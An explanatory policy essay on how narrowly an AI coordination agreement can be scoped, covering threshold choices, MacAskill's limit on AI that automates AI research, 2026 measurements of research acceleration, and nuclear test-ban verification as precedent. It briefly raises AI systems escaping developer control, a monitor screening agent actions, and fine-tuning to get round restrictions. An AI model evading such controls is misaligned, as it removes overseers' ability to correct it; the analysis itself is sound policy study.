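# Limiting AI coordination to the most dangerous capabilities: whether a narrow scope is enough, and where to draw the line

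## The question: how much of AI an agreement has to cover

Coordination on AI risk means that companies or states competing to build artificial intelligence agree to limit some of what they do with it. The agreement may be a treaty, matching national laws or a promise among firms. Its supporters want to prevent catastrophic harms such as a disease engineered with a model's help, a cyberattack that takes down essential services, or an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

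A worried company could in principle slow down alone, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list three pressures on the leading American developers not to. Competition has driven much of the progress, the White House does not want to lose its edge over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for very large stock-market listings. So when the heads of these companies called for slower development in 2026, they did so on the condition that rivals slow down too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

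Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes the limits of acting alone in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A developer with a lead can use it to do safety work, but only until its competitors catch up. It can also drop out of the race, but the remaining developers will continue to create the danger.

Whether rivals would hold back together depends on what each gains by racing instead. Carlsmith gives a simple example of an AI race that isn't a prisoner's dilemma, though people often picture the race as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and gets there first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Give extinction a value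 of 0 and a future under the country's own leadership a value of 1. If the rival rushes, getting there first is worth 0.5 and coming second at most 0.4, so the country does better to rush. If the rival waits, rushing is still worth 0.5, but waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of a future that the two countries share. Waiting is then better if that shared future is worth more than about 0.56.

Everyone rushing and everyone waiting are then both stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. Carlsmith cautions that a government that does not believe in the risk will rush whatever the others do. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as commonly believed, and points to four people in the race who say that AI poses a huge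 and imminent risk to humanity.

### Scope and participation

Anyone who drafts an agreement to limit AI has to settle its scope, meaning the AI systems, activities or uses it binds, and its participation, meaning the companies or states that sign up. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats the two as separate design choices for international bodies of every sort. A 1965 deal between the United States and Canada covered little more than trade in cars, while the United Nations is open to nearly all states and deals with almost anything.

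An AI agreement, too, can cover the most capable models but lack major signatories. Companies that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration of November 2026, promise to allow some independent testing of such models, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten companies had signed. The governments of the United States and China had not, and neither had Google or Meta.

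The two choices affect each other. An agreement that requires less should be easier to join, which is a large part of the appeal of a narrow scope. But drafters can also attract members by adding to an agreement. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. They add that one practical reason to want many members is that states left outside may evade or undermine the rules.

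Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses a bargaining model to show that, for a broad class of problems, an agreement can add members without demanding less of each if they may set their policies at different levels. Many scholars assume that a larger membership means weaker demands, but this assumption depends on all members having to adopt the same policy. On this reasoning, a company with the world's strongest model and a country with no large data centre could join the same agreement and have different obligations under it.

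### The argument for a narrow scope

The case for binding only a small part of AI has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Catastrophic risk from AI lies in a few capabilities and uses.
2. Only a few actors can produce them.
3. Someone can identify them in time, before they do the harm.
4. Restricting them leaves most of the benefits of AI intact.
5. An agreement on those capabilities and uses alone is therefore enough.

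*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research group Forethought, uses much of this reasoning to propose restricting mainly AI that can automate AI research. The first and third premises determine what an agreement should restrict. The second means an agreement needs few parties and inspections, and the fourth gives those parties a reason to sign.

People who fear many different harms reject the first premise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) lists risks that signatories might want to reduce: autonomous AI that could end in human extinction, military AI that upsets mutual deterrence, engineered pandemics, and rising unemployment. Carlsmith adds the concentration of power in a single company or government. No short list of capabilities obviously covers all of these. Mass unemployment, for example, would come from AI's general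 usefulness across many jobs, so a ban on help with pathogens would not prevent it. A defender of the narrow scope can reply that unemployment is not a catastrophe in the relevant sense, but that reply is harder to make about concentrated power.

The premise that few actors can build the dangerous systems rests on the high cost of the computing power needed to train the most capable models. Carlsmith explains why this barrier may not last, citing an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the leader stopped, a developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years at that rate, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. These figures assume that research continues at its present speed. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow it, though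 AI systems that do AI research could speed it up.

Danger may be hard to identify in time because new capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably as developers scale up their models, as Alaga and Schuett observe in *Coordinated pausing*. They propose that developers test frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the day) for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. But the test comes after someone has built the model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that a driver who has no idea where the edge is should stop the car, not merely slow down. Häggström is criticizing Amodei's plans for a slower pace, not a narrow scope, but the comparison also applies to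 any limit that begins at a point nobody can locate.

Critics of the fourth premise say that dangerous capabilities can't be separated from useful ones. For example, skill at finding software flaws helps both engineers who fix them and intruders who exploit them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that large models have both harmless and harmful uses, so risk often stems from capability itself. Carlsmith takes a middle position. He thinks developers may have a lot of room to build narrower or less autonomous systems that deliver many of the same benefits, but he expects the sacrifices to be greater than supporters of such "tool AI" tend to hope.

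One can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because the argument also assumes that the few actors able to build a dangerous system will all sign the agreement and comply with it. Partly for this reason, some critics want a far wider scope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting the advance of dangerous AI capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. Any benefits that depend on further advances in those capabilities would have to wait.

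Much of the disagreement is about what "enough" means. An agreement could be enough for one risk, such as engineered pathogens, if it kept models from helping people design and make them. The same agreement might do nothing about a system that escapes human control. To be enough for all catastrophic risk, an agreement would have to close every route to catastrophe, including routes nobody has yet described. Finke points out that signatories can agree to limit AI for different reasons, some caring most about unemployment and others about rogue systems. They would then also disagree about whether the agreement had worked. Calling an agreement "enough" also implies some level of risk the parties will accept. In Carlsmith's example, two countries that both wait still face a 10% chance of extinction.

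A second ambiguity is between two claims about scope. One is that the scope *may* be narrow, meaning that an agreement can leave most of AI alone and still work. The other is that it *must* include the riskiest capabilities, which sets a minimum and leaves open how much else the agreement should cover. Someone who wants to stop nearly all large-scale training can accept the second claim and reject the first. A narrow agreement can also fail to meet the minimum. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that talks between the two governments should concentrate on shared technical risks such as cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and failures of reliability, but a risk can be shared and easy enough to discuss without being the greatest one.

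### Five ways to draw the line

Once the parties know what worries them, they need a rule for deciding which AI to restrict. This rule is usually a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a fixed value on some measure gets more scrutiny.

The quantity is often a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger itself. Speed limits are meant to prevent dangerous driving, for example, but police use speed because it is easier to measure from the roadside than danger. The limit misses a drunk driver who stays below it and catches a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road. Any threshold can leave out something dangerous (under-inclusion) or catch something harmless (over-inclusion).

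Drafters of AI agreements have five main kinds of line to choose from.

**Training compute** is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a typical threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, so it suits rules that must apply early. However, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes compute as only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn only a proxy for risk.

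**Capability** lines are based on what a model can do, such as give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. They track the danger more closely, but testers cannot apply them until there is a model to test.

**Estimated risk** combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The parties would agree on how likely a harm of a given severity can be before a developer has to stop or add safeguards. Estimated risk is the most direct of the five and the hardest to calculate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises starting with a limited number of scenarios because modeling every possible one is extremely difficult.

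**Use** lines restrict what people do with a system without limiting its capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes a voluntary example, in which Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on improving future ones. A use line is a red line if the parties forbid the use outright, whatever its benefit.

**Size of developer** means staff, revenue or a similar measure. A size threshold spares small firms the paperwork, and outsiders can often check the figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against such general measures because a small company can build a very influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. The threshold could also cover a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

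Parties can combine several types of threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) assigns different jobs to compute, capability and risk thresholds and denies that any of them can replace the others. On that view, compute is too crude to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The California experts would use it, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter to identify developers who deserve a closer look.

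*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that oversight should be proportionate to risk, so that governments do not needlessly catch and slow low-risk training runs. If an agreement is voluntary, each harmless project it covers is also a reason not to join. Raising a threshold spares more of those projects but also lets more dangerous ones through. Combining a compute threshold with a capability threshold involves a similar tradeoff. If a rule applies only to models that cross both, it covers fewer harmless models but misses dangerous ones that fall short of either threshold. If crossing one is enough, the rule misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones.

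## A proposal to restrict only AI that can automate AI research

Forethought published the philosopher William MacAskill's note on differential AI development in January 2026. The note is part of a series on how governments might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He presents it as work in progress on a line of research he doesn't currently plan to pursue.

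Earlier proposals for an international project, including MacAskill's own, would usually give it control of all frontier development above some compute threshold. He objects that this would prohibit the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. The Forethought note therefore proposes that governments limit only the most dangerous capabilities and encourage those that help people handle the risks of AI, using grants, prizes and promises to buy such systems once they exist. AI that is simply useful, such as a cancer-screening system, could go ahead without limits or special encouragement.

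### The two conditions

The international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that meet two conditions. The run must use more than a certain number of FLOP, a figure MacAskill leaves open. It must also aim at AI that can "meaningfully automate" machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Any company could still do an enormous run for cancer screening, which fails the second condition, or train a small model for AI research, which fails the first.

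A monopoly would move the automation of AI research into one organization rather than stop it. Forethought's companion note, *An international project to develop AGI*, argues that even a short monopoly would be desirable. The project could slow down at the most dangerous stage, when pausing for a few months at a time might be hugely valuable, and it could more easily protect its models from theft. Carlsmith, however, thinks centralizing AI development in a single project is one way restraint could do more harm than good, because whoever controlled the project could abuse that power.

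MacAskill ranks AI research first because he thinks the other dangers depend on it. Once AI can fully automate AI research, he expects progress to become super-exponential, meaning that each doubling of capability would take less time than the last, whereas in exponential growth the doubling time is fixed. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into 24 months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but a great deal could change before then.

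He thinks this speed would cause three problems. Developers would move quickly from AI that is easy to control to superintelligence that might be very hard to control. Society would have little time to respond to many other technological changes. And a company or country with a small lead could turn it into a decisive advantage over its rivals. If he is right, restricting this one capability would ease several of the worries that made a short list of dangerous capabilities look inadequate. But a model could help someone make a pathogen even if AI research didn't speed up, which is presumably why the second condition also mentions catastrophic technologies.

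The Forethought note describes two ways to put the restriction into law. In the permit version, a company needs permission for any training run above the compute threshold. It gets permission if the authorities trust it, it accepts oversight, and it agrees not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the ban version, companies don't need permission, but it is illegal to make a model above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation. MacAskill considers the permit system more restrictive and the ban riskier.

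The versions also treat accidents differently. A company with a permit promises not to try to build a general model that is very good at AI research. It could keep that promise and still end up with one, because capabilities can emerge that nobody planned. Under the ban, the company would have broken the law whatever it intended. The ban is therefore stricter about what training may produce, although the permit system is stricter about who may start it.

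Carlsmith describes a further problem with a permit system between rival states. An American company applying to train a model might have to show the international body its most sensitive methods. If some of the body's staff came from China, or secretly worked for China, the United States would expect those methods to leak. A national regulator avoids most of this problem because its staff can be neutral between the companies it supervises. The plain ban needs no applications, but any inspectors enforcing it would need much of the same access.

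### What companies and countries would gain

MacAskill claims the proposal has four advantages over a blanket ban on frontier development outside the project. One is that permitted AI could help people manage the rest of the transition. He calls this kind of AI "artificial wisdom", and it includes systems for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, rapid teaching, and finding trades or treaties that benefit both sides. Human thinking will not speed up much when AI does, so better advice would let decision-makers keep up for longer.

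The other three concern participation. Companies outside the project could keep doing cutting-edge research and profit from it, which should make the plan more acceptable to industry. Countries outside the project would have access to many advanced AI products, so they would have less reason to build a rival industry and more to lose by threatening the arrangement. Finally, it can be good for an adversary to have certain capabilities. For example, if the United States and a rival both had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties, both would gain.

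The proposal depends on permitted AI being very useful without being very good at AI research. The Forethought note cites chess and Go as narrow domains where computers are already superhuman, but these games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Good advice on a trade treaty requires knowledge of law, economics and the people involved, and a system with that knowledge may be hard to keep narrow.

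### The comparison with fraud

MacAskill accepts that nobody may be able to specify exactly which capabilities the rule prohibits, but he replies that financial fraud is illegal even though the law can't list every condition under which it occurs. Only a handful of companies could afford training runs above a high threshold, so intense supervision would be feasible. The project could audit a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the company. A company that cheated would risk being exposed by whistleblowers and losing its right to train models, and those responsible would risk jail. Companies could also make large profits without cheating.

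The comparison with fraud holds for deterrence, since people who can't tell exactly where fraud begins have a reason to stay well away from it, and AI companies might do the same. But courts judge fraud after the act, when they can examine what the accused did and knew and who lost money. A rule about AI research has to be enforced before training ends, or at the latest before anyone uses the finished model, because convicting a company's executives won't undo the research if the company has already used a forbidden model to design a better one.

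Fraud also usually involves someone who knows they are lying, whereas engineers partway through a training run may not know what the model will be able to do.

Audits during training answer part of this objection, but they also make the vagueness a bigger problem. An auditor has to decide, perhaps every few weeks, whether a run may continue, and needs a test with a pass mark to do so, even if the law contains only the phrase "meaningfully automate". A commenter on the Forethought note asked what a definition might look like, since a bright line seemed difficult to draw.

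A case from 2026 suggests how hard the auditor's job would be. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The reviewers would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. They accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Their own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. An auditor checking a model during training would not have months of public use to learn from.

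### Whether coding skill can be separated from AI research

MacAskill concedes that the agreement might fail to cover some dangerous capability, and that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). He allows that these problems may be too difficult. But he thinks helpful AI could bring such large benefits, including a lower risk of extinction, that a slightly higher risk from dangerous capabilities could be worth accepting.

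Requiring both conditions makes the second risk worse. Fine-tuning normally takes far less computing power than the original training. Suppose a company legally trains a large general model, and another company then fine-tunes it for AI research. Neither run meets both conditions, because the first is not aimed at AI research and the second uses too little compute. Drafters could close this gap by adding the compute of the original run to that of the fine-tuning. They would then have to track every copy of a large model, including any that its developer had released for anyone to download.

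A permitted model may share many skills with a forbidden one, which would make it easier to convert. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A company that trains a model to be an excellent programmer for banks and hospitals will give it many of the skills a machine-learning engineer needs. The company could leave machine-learning papers out of the training data or train the model to refuse AI research, but the model would keep its general skill, and fine-tuning could probably redirect that skill to AI research.

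Anthropic's business shows how closely the two uses are currently connected. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company told American regulators its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Claude also runs experiments, generates training data and automates safety audits. Anthropic sells Claude to customers too, and it told prospective investors that each version helps build the next and that this strengthens its leading position. This doesn't prove that the skills are inseparable, because Anthropic has had no reason to separate them. But it weakens MacAskill's claim that companies would have little incentive to cheat, because the rule would forbid something that at least one company considers a competitive advantage.

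Safety research raises the same difficulty. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of slowing down is to gain time for safety research, and he wants AI systems to do much of it because human researchers are scarce and slow. A model that can run experiments on making AI obey its developers can probably also run experiments on making AI more capable, and developers already use AI for both. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power in its AI research to safety, and about 12% of the computing power in the AI-driven part of that research, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Under MacAskill's monopoly, the international project could still automate safety research on its own models, but a company outside it might have to stop.

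Drafters might do better to distinguish between a model's uses than between its skills. A company could sell a model that is good at all kinds of programming and agree not to use it for AI research, or to wait before doing so, as in Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement. Companies can at least observe what their models do. Anthropic had around 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) working on research and engineering at any time in August 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that a monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. That monitor screened for harmful behavior, however, and an inspector would need one that could tell AI research from other programming.

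Restricting only AI that can automate AI research requires specifying what AI research consists of. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, has made a first attempt. Its researchers divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. An agreement could in principle forbid full automation of certain tasks on such a list. Epoch's researchers say they may have missed or misdescribed some tasks. Such errors are acceptable in research but would create loopholes in a treaty.

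### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale developed by Epoch. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

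These figures come from Anthropic itself, which calls the index a prototype. According to Mint, the company built it from internal records such as staff messages on Slack. That may be good enough for spotting a trend, but if the index decided whether a company could keep training models, the company's staff would have a strong reason to record their work differently.

The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to shorten the tasks that people still lead, or take over many more of them.

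In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition does not correspond to a level on Epoch's scale, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. The company also reports "strong progress" toward a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

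Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic found that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic. In November it estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR's researchers would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They based this largely on an index of many benchmark scores, which showed progress 1.9 times as fast as before. A few weeks earlier Anthropic had reported 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The researchers were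 confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

The summer and autumn findings conflict less than they seem to because Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period. If the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 without AI, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast. With METR's low and high estimates of 1.3 and 3 for the present pace, the results are roughly 1.2 and 2.1. Counting any help AI was already giving before October 2025 would raise all three results. A treaty that forbade models from "doubling the speed of research" would still have to specify which comparison applies.

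METR's estimate also has weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on messier work. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

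Anthropic also had the right to redact the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. MacAskill's auditors would face the same problem. Better evidence about automated research would be more useful to a competitor, so the auditors could show less of it to the other parties.

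### Whether developers have already crossed the line

In the first reading of Anthropic's index, a month after MacAskill published his note, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research. Whether Anthropic has since crossed the line he proposed depends on how one interprets that line.

If the line is full automation, nobody has been shown to have crossed it. METR's researchers cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said "We are not there yet" about recursive self-improvement, which the company defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Drawing the line at full automation fits MacAskill's main argument, since he expects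 the explosive growth to begin there.

But his rule refers to AI that can *meaningfully* automate research, and on any ordinary reading a model that leads a quarter of a frontier company's research already does that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has also passed a threshold in its own safety policy, for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes her remark and Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The data cover only a few months, so the dates are uncertain, but they suggest that the time between AI meeting one reading of the rule and meeting the other may be quite short.

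The word "improves" in the plain ban is also ambiguous because the baseline is unspecified. If the baseline is people working alone, today's best models already improve the automation of AI research, so companies would have to withdraw products they now sell. If it is the best existing model, the ban would cover only new models that do AI research better than their predecessors. That would spare current products and freeze this one skill at its present level. Companies would probably prefer the freeze, but it would preserve whatever acceleration they already have. It would also halt progress in general programming if that can't be separated from AI research.

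A line at full automation would be much easier for companies to accept, because it would forbid nothing they do now. But they could keep accelerating until just before they reached it. Regulators would then have to recognize the last step before companies took it, at a time when models were improving faster than ever.

### Aguirre's target: autonomy, generality and high capability

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would restrict AI by kind of system rather than by field of work. In Carlsmith's summary of Aguirre's 2025 proposal, developers would give up AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and build "tool AI" instead. Aguirre hopes that tools can provide much of what people want from advanced AI.

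His proposal also targets only systems that combine specific properties. There are three, and a developer can avoid the restriction by leaving out any one of them. For example, a program that is superhuman at predicting protein shapes is not general, and an assistant that answers questions on every subject but acts only when instructed is not autonomous. The proposal is therefore narrower than a limit on all frontier models. It is not strictly narrower than MacAskill's, though, because it would cover a highly capable autonomous agent that ran businesses but had no particular talent for AI research. MacAskill would allow that agent unless it could produce some other catastrophic technology.

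On the other hand, Aguirre's target could miss much of what METR measured. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. A very capable assistant under close human direction might count as a tool, so a company could use many of them to accelerate its research without breaking the rule. The rule would begin to constrain the company as the assistants took over longer stretches of work, which METR saw signs of. Autonomy comes in degrees, as Epoch's scale illustrates, so this rule would need a cutoff too. People could easily dispute whether it should cover AL4, where a human supervises but the AI does most of the task.

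Carlsmith expects tool AI to require greater sacrifices than its supporters hope, and he thinks that permanently losing the main benefits of superintelligence could itself be a catastrophe. He therefore treats tool AI as a temporary stage and wants any restriction to tool AI to come with a plan for what follows, such as safety research that would eventually let developers build more powerful systems.

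Carlsmith's arithmetic on delay gives an idea of how long the stage could last. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he assumes a yearly risk of around 0.1% that something other than AI destroys civilization or permanently ruins its future. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilization, and the higher one to someone who counts only people now alive. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for a few years, but perhaps not for decades. Tools that cured diseases or helped prevent pandemics would reduce the harm from waiting, so the restriction could reasonably last longer if Aguirre is right about how much they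 can do.

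## Two earlier limits on dangerous technology: nuclear tests and chemical weapons

Nobody has tried a rule like MacAskill's or Aguirre's, but governments have had narrow limits on other dangerous technologies for decades. The nuclear test treaties left some tests legal and relied on measurements from thousands of kilometers away. The chemical weapons convention had to address substances that factories also use to make plastics and shampoo.

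### The ban that left out underground tests

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Pacific, and the explosion was more than twice as powerful as expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the U.S. Congress, traces worldwide interest in a test ban to such accidents. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" in 1954.

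The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958, but the treaty they signed in August 1963 was partial. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the text in Hansard (1963), the record of Britain's Parliament, it prohibits explosions elsewhere only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them.

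This line largely followed what each side could verify. Debris from an explosion in the open air drifts abroad, where other countries can collect it. An underground explosion produces seismic waves, which monitors have to distinguish from those of an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The negotiators couldn't agree on how to check underground tests, so they left them out of the treaty.

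The treaty was quite successful against fallout, the danger that had first alarmed the public. The Office of Technology Assessment credits it with eliminating a major environmental hazard among the countries that joined. It did much less to limit weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and went on developing new types of warheads. The office found no decline in testing and counted more than 1,600 nuclear explosions worldwide between 1954 and 1988. About three quarters of the roughly 2,000 tests ever conducted were underground.

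More than 100 other countries signed the treaty, but most had no nuclear weapons to test. France and China, two of the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964, did not join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

### The cap of 150 kilotons

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each country had exceeded that limit many times in the previous decade, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. But the limit was to take effect only on March 31, 1976, which left almost 21 months for larger tests.

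Politics played a large part in choosing the cap on test size. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a member of one of the delegations recalls that a cap allowing a one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) test would have been hard to justify to other countries. He expected a figure such as 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. The delegation left the choice to the two countries' leaders at their meeting.

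The treaty covered weapons tests, but both governments also wanted rules for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for excavation. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* (1976) acknowledges that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of weapons and peaceful devices, so a country could have tested a large weapon and called it engineering. The two governments closed this gap in 1976 with a second treaty that applied the same 150-kiloton cap to each peaceful explosion and allowed up to 1,500 kilotons for a group set off together. MacAskill's second condition has a similar weakness, because it depends partly on what a company says a training run is for.

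### How geology led to accusations of cheating

Neither country could routinely measure explosions at the other's test site, so American analysts estimated the yield (the energy released) of Soviet tests from seismic waves. They first calculated a magnitude:

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *B*

Here *A* is the height of the wave on the recording, after correction for the instrument, *T* is the duration of one cycle and *B* corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as high adds one unit of magnitude. The analysts then converted magnitude into yield, *Y*, with an equation of this form:

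*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + bias correction

They obtained the constants *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield, mainly American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara.

The bias correction was needed because the rock under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly. An explosion there therefore registers about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher than an identical one in Nevada.

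Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, that small difference in magnitude means a large difference in estimated yield. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield, and the magnitudes measured for tests in Kazakhstan are 0.35 units too high. An analyst who ignored the geology would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, and would mistake a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons for an illegal one of about 410 kilotons.

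American officials did make a correction, but scientific panels repeatedly told them it was too small, and the officials raised it several times over about a decade. The government kept its constants secret. Outside scientists could still do the calculation because the United States had published the yields of enough of its Nevada tests, as Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained in *Physics Today*.

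*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, treated Soviet violations as fact. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the cap.

The Office of Technology Assessment found the seismic evidence of Soviet violations weak. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton cap, depending on the method used. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number came out above the cap. Random error was enough to explain this, since about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons will have estimates above that. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986 at between 140 and 176 kilotons, averaging about 153.

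The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan also raised suspicion because they became markedly bigger two years after the treaty's signing. But test sizes had followed a similar pattern in the two years before it, and the Soviet Union may also have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from an Arctic site.

The study also argues that random error is of little use to a cheater. Officials often described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates would fall between half and twice the true yield. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a country testing at 200 kilotons has about a 13% chance of a reading above 300 on each test, and about a 74% chance of at least one such reading over ten tests. But ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons would also carry about a 22% chance of a reading that high, so a single high reading can't prove a violation. Systematic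 error, such as the difference in geology, is more dangerous because it always acts in the same direction. A government that understood such an error before its rival did might be able to exploit it.

### Direct measurement and ratification

The U.S. Senate declined to approve the 1974 treaty for years, partly because of doubts about how accurately Soviet tests could be measured. Ratification would have improved the measurements, because the treaty required the two countries to exchange geological data and the results of calibration explosions once it was in force. Critics replied that the Soviet Union could supply false figures that nobody could check.

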